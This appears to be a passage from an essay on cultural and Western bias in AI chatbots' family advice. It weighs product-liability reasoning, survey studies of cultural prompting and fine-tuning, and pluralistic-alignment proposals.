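The test requires a specific alternative to compare with the product. "The same model, with an instruction to ask what the family expects before giving advice" is specific enough, but "a less Western model" is too vague. The test also requires evidence that the alternative was available at the time and would have reduced the bias, and an estimate of its drawbacks. These include its financial cost and any harm to other users, such as people who find the extra question intrusive or who need protection from their families. The comparison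 can't be as precise as Geistfeld's, because nobody can put a price on a family quarrel. But courts already weigh pain and lost privacy without exact prices, and some alternatives have such small drawbacks that a rough estimate is enough.

The burden of proof also matters. Under the Restatement, the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. This would be very hard to show for a chatbot, since only the developer knows which corrections it tried and why it stopped. Under the EU directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can also lower the standard of proof if a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The same approach seems fair outside court. A developer that calls its model's bias unavoidable should publish the corrections it tried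 and what each one did.

Under the directive, a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so a developer isn't at fault merely because a competitor's model is less biased. But a manufacturer that argues nobody could have discovered a defect must show this for the whole period in which it controls the product. A company controls an online chatbot for as long as it can update it. Unlike the saw maker, who loses control of the saw when it leaves the shop, OpenAI can change the answer that the woman in Jakarta will get tomorrow. A bias that was unavoidable at launch may therefore become the developer's responsibility once someone finds a reasonable way to remove it.

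Executive Order 14319 looks like an exception to the test, because it lets a developer disclose a judgment that it encoded on purpose, even though the developer could always remove it. The order probably allows this because the buyer is a federal agency, which can demand documents, test the model, buy another one or cancel the contract, and so is in a good position to decide whether it minds the bias. This fits Scanlon's view that a warning relieves the person who gives it only if other people had a good enough opportunity to avoid the danger. The same reasoning gives developers some room to build models with openly stated values, such as a chatbot for a religious charity, and offer them to people who want them.

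That reasoning doesn't apply to the woman in Jakarta, who can't inspect the model or negotiate its terms, or to her brother, who isn't even a customer. For them, how much OpenAI's acknowledgement counts depends on whether the company could have reduced the bias at a reasonable cost before releasing the model, and whether it could do so now.

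## How far the bias can be corrected

The less it would have cost a developer to reduce a bias, the less acknowledging the bias excuses leaving it in place, at least if the reasonable-alternative test from product liability law applies. Users can reduce a bias by rewording their questions, and deployers can do so by changing a product's settings. Developers can retrain the model, change its training text or build a separate model for a region.

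### Prompts written by the user

Cultural prompting does not change the model itself, and its results varied widely by country in Tao and colleagues' study of older OpenAI models. In a broader test from July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B (*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*). They used 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and Hindi in India, but did not include Indonesia.

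Each model answered every question in the local language with no mention of a country, and then with one of three additions. For Kenya, these were:

- "I am from Kenya."
- "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

The researchers measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the answers people in that country gave. They compared this with the distance for the model's answer to the plain English question. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, a model that says no is 0.62 away from them, and one that says yes is 0.38 away. Switching from no to yes closes 39% of the gap, and no single answer can do better because the people disagree.

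The table shows how much of the average gap each prompt closed, calculated from the researchers' figures. A minus sign means the answers moved further from people's.

| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
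| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Country instructions usually moved the models' answers toward the real distributions, but not far. The answers changed much more than they improved. For example, stating the user's country moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average, but brought them only 0.007 closer to people's. Each model answered only once per question and prompt, so differences of a few points may be noise. Gemini's figures leave out about a fifth of the prediction questions, which it refused or answered too vaguely to score. It refused most often in Arabic.

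Prediction worked best for countries that differ sharply from the English-speaking world, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for questions about religion. It helped little for the United States, Canada and Britain, where Qwen's answers got worse on average. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models have a coarse picture of each country, which helps when the differences are large and obvious but leads to errors when a small adjustment is needed. The models predicted trust in institutions especially poorly. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and failed to predict the high level in China. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

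The study didn't measure stereotyping, though these mistakes may look like stereotypes. The models answered multiple-choice questions and couldn't explain their choices, whereas an earlier study by Durmus and colleagues had found stereotypes in models' explanations. Wedgwood and colleagues do warn that country prompts can encourage stereotypes. If the woman in Jakarta writes that she is Indonesian, the chatbot might assume that she will do what her parents want.

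She could describe her family's values instead. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model write 93,312 characters, one for each combination of ten features such as religiosity, trust and views on raising children. Without a character to play, the model they tested leaned secular and toward self-expression. With these characters, its answers covered far more of the cultural map than countries do, and broadly followed the patterns of real groups. This suggests that models can represent many values if someone spells them out. "My family expects the eldest to help with school fees" may work better than "I am from Indonesia", though the study tested survey answers, not advice.

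Cultural prompting puts the most work on the people the default serves worst. Someone who shares the model's values doesn't have to do anything. The woman in Jakarta would have to know that the bias exists, work out which way it runs, find wording that helps and use it each time she asks for advice. She never saw OpenAI's help page, so she has no reason to start. Even if she had read it, she would probably just mention her country, and mentioning a country closed at most a tenth of the gap. Her parents and brother can't add anything to her prompt.

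### Default settings chosen by the deployer

A deployer can write an instruction once in the system prompt so that users don't have to write it themselves. The simplest instruction would state the user's country, but the figures for "I am from Kenya" and its equivalents suggest that this would achieve little. Offering the chatbot in the local language isn't a dependable correction either, because three of the four models gave answers further from those of local people when the researchers translated the questions and changed nothing else.

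The models were better at predicting what other people think than at taking a user's country into account. A deployer could therefore have the model first predict how people in Indonesia would see a problem, then use that prediction when it writes its advice. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test this, and any mistake in the prediction, like the one about trust in India, would affect every user's advice.

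A country default would also be wrong for many of the people it covers, given how little the Indonesians in Supryadi and colleagues' study agreed with one another. Instructing the model to ask what the user and her family expect avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to guess. The deployer only has to add a line of text, and the user only has to answer one more question. Anthropic found that system prompts can substantially change political even-handedness, which is some reason to expect the instruction to have an effect, but someone still needs to test it on family dilemmas.

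Many people use a chatbot directly from its developer. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it can't leave the default settings to another company.

### Further training on local answers

Developers can also train a finished model on local people's answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) tried this with LoRA, a method that needs little computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. They tested the model on a single survey question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. The model answered for 63 groups in the United States, China and Slovakia, defined by sex, age and education, and they measured how far its answers were from each group's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

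Bielik, a Polish model, did worst for Americans. When it answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 about 90% of the time, although 37% of such men choose 10. The researchers took the five groups with the clearest mismatch, all American, and trained Bielik on their most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. The training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

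| Groups | Average change in distance | Groups that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The five American groups used in training | −16.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | 6 of 12 |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | 20 of 23 |
| Chinese groups | +50.2% | 3 of 23 |

For the five groups used in training, the average distance fell from 0.342 to 0.284. This improvement reflects a kind of real learning, since the training data included none of their answers about religion. But the add-on made Bielik's answers rate God as more important for everyone, which suited Americans and Slovaks but was wrong for the Chinese, 52% of whom choose 1. After training, the five worst-served groups were all older Chinese people. A developer that checked only the average for the 58 groups left out of training would have found no significant change.

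The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training on five Chinese groups made its answers worse for four of them, by 13.5% to 24%. Qwen's size, earlier training or larger initial error may explain this, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

The harm to the Chinese groups arose because one add-on applied to everybody. A developer could train several and load a different one for each user. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier system, OpinionGPT, that has eleven add-ons and lets users choose among them. Using separate add-ons would prevent some of the harm, but someone would again have to decide which one the woman in Jakarta gets.

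Training on survey answers can also make a model understate disagreement within a country. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict individuals' survey answers from short descriptions of them, using data from twelve countries. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, a version of Tulu 3, from 49.7% to 57.9% and brought its predictions about a fifth closer to the real distributions. But the spread of its predictions, measured by standard deviation, fell from 64% of the spread in people's real answers to 50%. For Nigeria it was only 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for rich Western countries.

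This happens partly because it can improve accuracy. Someone who always guessed a country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, while treating everyone in the country as identical. Making the model choose its answers more randomly hardly helped. Mixing in predictions from a model without the later training raised the overall spread from 51% to 62%, but Nigeria's reached only 36%. A developer that trained a chatbot on the most common Indonesian answers might therefore replace the assumption that the woman decides for herself with one that every Indonesian puts the family first.

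Feedback from local people might preserve more of these differences if the raters disagree and the developer keeps their disagreements. The raters' values seem to matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on preferences reflecting Japanese morals, written in English, did better than one trained on Western norms in Japanese. Bhatia and colleagues found that feedback works best on answers that differ sharply in values, so raters in Jakarta would need to see at least one answer that starts with the household, rather than two polite versions of the same advice about boundaries.

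A newer method, activation steering, adjusts the numbers inside a model while it produces an answer. It can steer a model toward a particular culture without retraining, but *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the same technique can push a model away from a culture or turn a minority view into its main answer.

### Changes to the training text

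A developer can also change the text the model first learns from. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham recommend that companies help digitise local archives and community media and license them, with fair payment and community control. This would give a model material it has never seen, such as Indonesian families' own accounts of how they settle quarrels. The method only works where such material exists and its owners agree. It is also slower than the other methods because the developer has to repeat or extend the most expensive stage of training.

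Later training might also undo the benefit. Ziaei found that before post-training, the answers of Llama 3.1 70B had 122% of the spread of people's answers. The first stage of post-training cut this to 59% and raised accuracy by less than one point. Rozado, whose work Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise, found that political leanings mostly appeared during fine-tuning. If cultural leanings develop in the same way, a developer that adds Indonesian archives but keeps its old fine-tuning examples may see little change in the advice. Kerche and colleagues did not test their proposal, so its effect on a model's values is unknown.

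### Separate regional models

Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, argue for aligning models locally. They found that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony. Other results are less encouraging. The four Chinese models Nguyen and Ahmad tested leaned toward self-expression like the other models they tested, and Qwen3-4B fitted Chinese respondents worse than it fitted Americans or Slovaks. It repeatedly rated the importance of God at 7 or 8, while the Chinese average is 2.8.

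Wedgwood and colleagues tested three small regional models, each on its own region. When the Arabic model Jais was asked to predict local answers, its responses moved 0.022 further from those of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four large models' responses moved 0.036 to 0.121 closer. Responses from Airavata, a Hindi model, moved 0.031 closer to those of Indians, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when playing a Russian, but much worse when predicting what Russians would say.

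This comparison is a little unfair to the regional models, because it measures how much each one improves on its own plain English answers. A model whose answers were already close to those of local people would have less room to improve. The regional models were also much smaller than their rivals. Still, local origin doesn't guarantee local values. A company that builds an Indonesian model from translated American examples, or from another chatbot's output, may reproduce the bias it wanted to escape.

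### The argument that the bias is structural

Kerche and colleagues think none of these methods will get rid of the problem, because bias is "an inherent property of LLM platforms". Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini. Each question made the model choose between two places, for example by asking which of two countries has smarter people. They asked about every pair once in each order, and ranked the places by how consistently the model chose them.

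Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, report that ChatGPT tended to rate rich and Western regions as smarter, happier and more innovative, and ranked almost all low-income countries near the bottom for intelligence. A model could have this bias about places without favouring any group's values, but the same explanation applies to both kinds of bias. For centuries, publishers, universities and archives in rich countries produced most of the writing that survives, and a model learns the associations common in that writing. More data doesn't change this history, and companies may improve their scores on an audit without changing much else.

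OpenAI disputes the study's relevance. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026) said research using "forced-choice prompts and older models" doesn't reflect typical use or how current models behave. The company said it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default and that it keeps improving how the model handles subjective comparisons.

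The objection to the method is fair, and the researchers largely concede it. They write that forced choices suppress nuance and may hide the effects of corrections. They also used only English. When they asked ChatGPT in the ordinary way which country is best, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western, so a freer format doesn't necessarily remove the bias. OpenAI's reply, as Axios reports it, included no figures for newer models.

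OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which covers a different bias, reports that users' names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some areas with older models. The difference hints at progress, although the first figure is an overall rate and the second comes from the worst areas of older models.

The audit suggests that developers can suppress some biases. About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was insulting, such as which country has uglier people, and least often when it was about safety or corruption. The researchers suspect that human feedback trained the model to avoid personal insults. If so, the developer corrected what its raters noticed, though a refusal may hide an association that is still in the model.

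Calling the bias "structural" describes where it comes from but doesn't establish how much of it a developer can remove. If it comes from the written record, it should return in each new model trained on that record, so developers will have to correct it repeatedly. Kerche and colleagues didn't test any corrections, and they expect their own proposals to "at best reduce harm". Developers therefore have good reason not to promise an unbiased model, but little excuse for leaving the bias as it is.

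### Correctable and residual bias

The evidence allows a rough division between the parts of the bias that developers can correct now and the parts that would probably remain.

| Part of the bias | Current evidence | Provisional status |
|---|---|---|
| Giving family advice without asking what the family expects | A model can ask, but the effect on its advice needs testing | Probably correctable |
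| Distance from local views on religion and work | Prediction prompts reduce it in most models | Partly correctable |
| Distance from local views on institutions and democracy | Prompts help little, and sometimes do harm | Mostly residual for now |
| Treating a country as if everyone agreed | Survey training makes it worse, and mixing models restores only part of the spread | Mostly residual for now |
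| Gaps and clichés inherited from the written record | Nobody has tested the proposed archives | Unknown |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its average distance from local answers from 0.343 to 0.270, so at least a fifth of the gap in its survey answers was correctable with one sentence. The remaining 0.270 doesn't measure how much bias is uncorrectable, because some of it is ordinary disagreement among people, which no single answer can match, and other corrections might reduce the rest. The gain may be smaller when models give advice, because they don't always behave as their survey answers suggest.

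To find the residual bias, a developer would have to try the reasonable corrections, alone and together, on the kind of advice people ask for. The developer would have to check the results for each group, because Bielik's average hid a large loss for the Chinese, and decide whose answers the model should move toward, because matching a survey more closely isn't always better. Any bias that remained would count as residual only until someone found a better method.

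Much of this testing takes little time, as the 14 minutes spent on Bielik show. A developer that hasn't done it can accurately call its model biased but has no grounds for calling the bias unavoidable. In the Jakarta case, the chatbot's most obvious fault was that it treated the parents' wishes as a pressure to manage without asking what the household needed. One more line in the system prompt may be enough to correct that.

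## What to aim at if no model can be neutral

Telling the model to ask what the family expects would probably improve its advice to the woman in Jakarta, but it wouldn't make that advice neutral. Asking assumes that her parents' wishes are relevant to her career, and some people think they aren't. A developer could argue in defence that every model has some values, so removing one bias only installs another, and the honest course is to declare the values and let people choose. If the developer is right, acknowledging a bias isn't a poor substitute for correcting it, because there is no neutral model to correct it toward.

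### Why no answer is neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be neutral, in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moderate views are political too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. In practice, models also choose their words partly at random, so one that was balanced on average could still give a particular person a slanted answer.

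Family advice raises the same difficulties. If the chatbot suggested a compromise, such as moving away and sending money home, it would take a position. If it refused to discuss the quarrel, the outcome would depend more on whoever has the most power in the family. If it set out the arguments and left the choice to her, it would treat the decision as hers, which her parents might dispute.

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought that nobody could achieve all three, and that neutral effects were plainly impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably shift public opinion. OpenAI's position makes more sense in these terms, because a company can sincerely aim to favour no culture and still release a chatbot that nudges many families in the same direction.

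### The same dispute about scientists

Philosophers of science have long argued about what researchers should do with values they can't keep out of their work. Elliott and Resnik discuss a dispute over chemicals that interfere with hormones in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (2014). Eighteen journal editors had accused the European Commission of planning to regulate these chemicals in ignorance of basic toxicology. Other scientists replied that nobody should mix science with policy. An investigation found that 17 of the 18 editors had ties to regulated industries.

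Elliott and Resnik think neither camp could have avoided value judgements. How much evidence to demand before restricting a chemical depends partly on whether needless regulation or preventable illness seems worse. They conclude that scientists should be as open as possible about their values, because hiding them may damage objectivity and public trust.

But readers often can't do anything with this openness. The philosopher Schroeder, in *Democratic Values*, gives the example of the Global Burden of Disease Study, which reported in 1996 that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden. Its researchers had given more weight to health lost in midlife than in infancy or old age, and more to health lost sooner than later. Without those two choices, the figure falls to 5.6%. The researchers acknowledged both, but Schroeder has counted more than ten choices that made a real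 difference to the results, and a non-expert could hardly work out how they interact. In such cases, he writes, transparency "doesn't amount to much more than a warning". He thinks it works better for simple choices, such as whether a study counts a non-consensual kiss as sexual assault, because readers can see the alternative and may be able to count the cases again.

A language model is much more like the disease study than the kiss. Its developer couldn't list all the value choices behind an answer, let alone explain what each one did. Elliott (2019), who has defended openness for years, concedes in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* that transparency is "only a limited solution". Someone who disagrees with how researchers analysed their data can reanalyse it, but someone who disagrees with which data they collected usually needs a new study. Similarly,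 chatbot users can reword a question but can't replace the training text. Elliott therefore also requires that value judgements reflect widely recognised ethical principles or, where those are unsettled, society's broad priorities, and that the people affected have a say in them.

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be transparent, or even honest. One of his reasons is that many people believe good science is free of values, so they may wrongly dismiss research if scientists reveal theirs. This worry is partly justified in his example, climate science, because the finding that human activity is warming the planet doesn't depend on contested values. A chatbot's advice about a family does depend on contested values, so a user who trusts it less after learning about the model's values isn't making a mistake. John's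 argument gives a developer a better reason to word its statement about the model's values precisely than to say nothing.

### What happens when scientists state their values

Researchers can test whether scientists lose trust by being open about their values. For *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed each of 494 Americans a slide by a fictional scientist about BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Some slides began by stating that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, and others stated no priority. Each slide concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't.

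On a seven-point scale, the statement about growth lowered trust in Spence by 0.89 points and the one about public health by 0.46. In a second experiment, 482 people saw Spence recommend stricter or looser regulation. The growth statement lowered trust by 1.05 points, while the public health statement had no clear effect. Stating values did not reliably raise Spence's credibility with any group. Even people who put public health first trusted Spence less when Spence stated the same priority and then concluded that BPA was harmful. They may have suspected that Spence based the conclusion on those values.

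Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people. Stating a value lowered Spence's perceived trustworthiness by 0.12 points (95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.28 to a rise of 0.04), compared with a drop of 0.52 in the same analysis of the original data. Participants who shared Spence's values did not clearly trust Spence more. Which value Spence stated did matter, and trust was about 0.6 points higher for public health than for economic growth. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may have got people used to scientists who talk about protecting public health. Their sample contained more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and both teams studied only Americans and only BPA.

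So a developer has no strong reason to fear losing much trust by stating its model's values, but it does have a reason to choose flattering words. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a similar temptation, because openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. "Our model respects your right to decide" sounds much better than "our model tends to neglect your family", though both could describe the same advice. OpenAI's word "skewed" is at least unflattering. Neither experiment tested whether people could work out how Spence's values had affected the conclusion. People would need to do something similar with a chatbot's answer to use an acknowledgement to correct for its bias.

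### Three ways to serve people who disagree

A developer has alternatives to picking one set of values and announcing it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could serve people whose values conflict. Suppose the woman asks whether to take the job or stay and help with her brother's school fees. In an invented survey, 50% of Indonesian adults would tell her to go and send money home, 30% to stay until her brother finishes school, and 20% to go and let her parents manage.

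Under **Overton pluralism**, a model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if it has some but not conclusive evidence behind it, or if a significant part of the population would accept it. The woman would read the case for all three options in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

**Steerable pluralism** lets someone choose the perspective. The model receives a question and an attribute, such as a culture or a school of thought, and its answer must faithfully reflect that attribute. If she asked for the view of someone who puts family first, the reply would start from what the household needs, and if she asked for the view of someone who prizes independence, it would start from her career.

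Under **distributional pluralism**, the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, P(y | x), should equal the share of a population who would give that answer. If a thousand women asked the question, the model would tell about 500 to go and send money, 300 to stay, and 200 to go and let their parents manage. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a strange way to advise anyone, because each woman would get her answer more or less at random.

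These aims call for different acknowledgements. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they involve different claims and so need different evidence.

| Aim | Main difficulty | What an acknowledgement should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Present the reasonable views | Someone has to decide what is reasonable | Who decided and how, and which views the model tends to leave out |
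| Adapt to a chosen perspective | Broad labels such as "Indonesian" invite stereotypes | The lean when nobody chooses, the perspectives on offer, and how faithful each one is |
| Match a population | Common views crowd out rare ones | Which population, which survey and when, and the remaining gap with its margin of error |

Evidence of faithfulness has to show more than that the answers change. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changed answers may be hardly any closer to those of local people. OpenAI's sentence about Western views covers only part of one row, the one on how a model leans when nobody chooses a perspective.

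Presenting several views is getting easier. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several models built for particular communities, and needed another model to merge their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbots' longer answers already typically include a few perspectives. But these can all reflect the same values, as when a chatbot suggests three ways of setting boundaries with one's parents and all three assume that one should set them.

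### Where acknowledgement ranks among the options

Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality is impossible, but they propose eight ways to approximate it rather than concluding that developers should just declare their biases. In a single response, a model can refuse the question, avoid it by saying something related, present the reasonable views, or give an answer with a label describing its slant. Developers can also design a whole system to treat all users alike or to mirror each user's own views, or they can document its biases. The last approach relies on having many different systems.

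The researchers rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it leaves to the user. Labels and documents, the two techniques that amount to acknowledgement, pass on usefulness, clarity and control but fail on safety and fairness because the slanted content remains. Presenting the reasonable views passes on fairness but fails on clarity and safety, since long answers can overwhelm people and weak views can gain undue credit from appearing next to strong ones. These ratings are judgements, but the researchers share the developer's premise and still count acknowledgement as one flawed option among several.

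They also tested which techniques models were using in early 2025. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in 20.8% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with only 75% of its labels, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that models trained in the same unequal world can vary widely in how often they take sides.

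Fisher and colleagues suggest acknowledging bias with a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would break down a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and describe their possible sources, including the training data and the people who rated answers. The researchers want separate labels for different countries and languages because biases vary by region. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

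### Whether people have a choice

People can choose among openly biased models only if the models' biases differ. Newspapers offer some precedent, since a reader who knows that one paper leans left can buy another. Fisher and colleagues write that a comparable range of AI systems "has yet to emerge". Most models they know of lean liberal, a few large companies hold much of the power in the industry, and developers don't commonly publish their models' political biases. The range of cultural values looks no wider, since the models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the cultural map all leaned the same way.

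A defender of acknowledgement can reply that the choice doesn't have to be between companies. One steerable chatbot could offer many perspectives, with a notice such as "This chatbot tends to put individual choice first. Tap here for a view that starts with the family." That would be an improvement, and it would meet more of Scanlon's conditions for a meaningful choice than a help page does. But the notice would then depend on a correction, because somebody would have to build the family-first view and check that it wasn't a caricature.

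Choice also has a drawback its defenders tend to overlook. Schroeder worries that if people rely only on scientists who share their values, each side of a dispute will end up with its own science and attribute every disagreement to values, even when one side has made a mistake. Families could have the same problem. The daughter's chatbot would tell her she is entitled to leave, her father's would tell him she owes it to them to stay, and both would be more certain of their views when they discussed it.

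### Some biases are worse than others

Models can be biased to different degrees even if none can be perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues rely here on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For example, a judge who can't get rid of every prejudice can still reduce bias by refusing to hear a case about a cousin.

People can recognise some faults without a neutral standpoint. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) describes a 2021 test in which an early version of GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. The summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a call for immigration control. Whatever their views on guns or migration, readers can see that these summaries are wrong because they replace the values in the original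 texts. The model is obsolete, but comparing the values in an output with those in the original still works as a check. If the woman tells a chatbot that her brother's schooling matters to her and it treats this as a pressure to manage, it has also replaced the value she expressed.

Johnson and colleagues compare bias to the position from which someone takes a photograph, which nobody can remove but anyone can take into account. The comparison is apt, and it helps the critics of acknowledgement at least as much as its defenders, because a photographer has to stand somewhere but can usually step back far enough to include someone who would otherwise be left out.

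Sorensen and colleagues' work on benchmarks provides a more formal test. Model A is a Pareto improvement on model B if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are how well a model serves different groups, then a correction that helps Indonesians and makes nobody worse off passes the test, even though the corrected model still has values. The Bielik add-on fails because it helped Americans at the expense of the Chinese. When a correction fails, the developer has to decide whose loss matters more. It is then fair to object that the developer has exchanged one bias for another, but that objection doesn't apply to corrections that pass.

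### Minorities within a culture

Correcting a model to match local opinion also creates a serious problem, because it can fail people who need a different view. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to give the most common answer in each country. A gay man asks how to tell his parents about his partner, in a country where most survey respondents say homosexuality is never justifiable. The corrected chatbot would tell him that he is doing wrong, while the earlier version, with its Western lean, would have served him better. The woman in Jakarta could be in a similar position if she turned to a chatbot because everyone she knows had already told her to stay.

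Matching the whole distribution of a population's opinions instead of the most common answer doesn't solve this. Sorensen and colleagues note that a model which does so repeats common opinions more often, even harmful ones. They also don't claim to know which population a general chatbot should match.

Schroeder addresses this problem in science. He wants researchers to base their main results on democratic values, meaning the values of the public or its representatives, and to publish alternative results for people who disagree. He would first remove values that conflict with people's equal worth, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on false beliefs. Groups that have suffered exclusion may also deserve more weight than their numbers alone would give them. He admits that some people would still lose nearly every time, and that they have the most compelling complaint.

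Filtering would help the gay man, but a developer that filters is applying a principle of equal worth that some majorities reject, not just reflecting the public. Defenders of acknowledgement can fairly say this supports their view, since the correction brings in a value that somebody chose, and the developer ought to declare it.

An example of Schroeder's suggests a way to limit the damage. Sally is unusually cautious about her health, and a study based on the public's values finds a pesticide safe. Schroeder thinks she should accept that result as a basis for government policy but can reasonably ignore it when she decides what to spray in her own garden. Public values should count for much less in private decisions. A ministry's chatbot that explains who should get housing first might properly follow what Indonesians as a whole think is fair. There is much less reason for a chatbot to do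 so when it advises one woman about her own family. It would do better to ask what matters to her and her relatives, then include views she may not have considered.

The public could still have a say in which views those are. Schroeder suggests that small panels of citizens could help establish democratic values, and Fisher and colleagues recommend research on democratic input into AI. A panel of Indonesians might decide which considerations a chatbot should raise in a family quarrel without deciding how the quarrel should end, which would leave people free to dissent. But Elliott warns that the results of such exercises depend heavily on who takes part and whether anyone listens to them. A panel of people who already use chatbots in Jakarta would probably not include many parents like hers.

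### Values worth keeping

Some of a model's values may be worth keeping because they are good, whatever the surveys find. Fisher and colleagues asked models about 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they had decided in advance needed no balancing. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. Johnson and colleagues point out that critics have accused the Declaration of privileging Western liberal values, so a little balance may be reasonable on some articles. But the Declaration also forbids slavery, and few people anywhere would want a chatbot to balance that article with arguments for slavery.

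Johnson and colleagues are pluralists about values, meaning they think several conflicting values can be legitimate. They distinguish this from relativism, the view that there are no shared standards for judging values. A pluralist can accept both putting the family first and putting one's own plans first as decent ways to live, and still reject forcing a daughter to marry. A developer that agrees should protect the daughter whatever country she lives in, and say openly that it does.

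The developer would then owe people an argument for the value. "No model is neutral" can't be that argument, because it would excuse any values, including the opposite ones. The critics' best reply is that developers will find merit in whatever their models already do, and so treat an accident of the training text as a principle. One safeguard is to check how much of the model's behaviour the principle supports. Respect for the woman's right to decide is a good reason for the model not to order her to stay, but it doesn't justify leaving out her brother's schooling or describing her parents' wishes as a pressure to manage.
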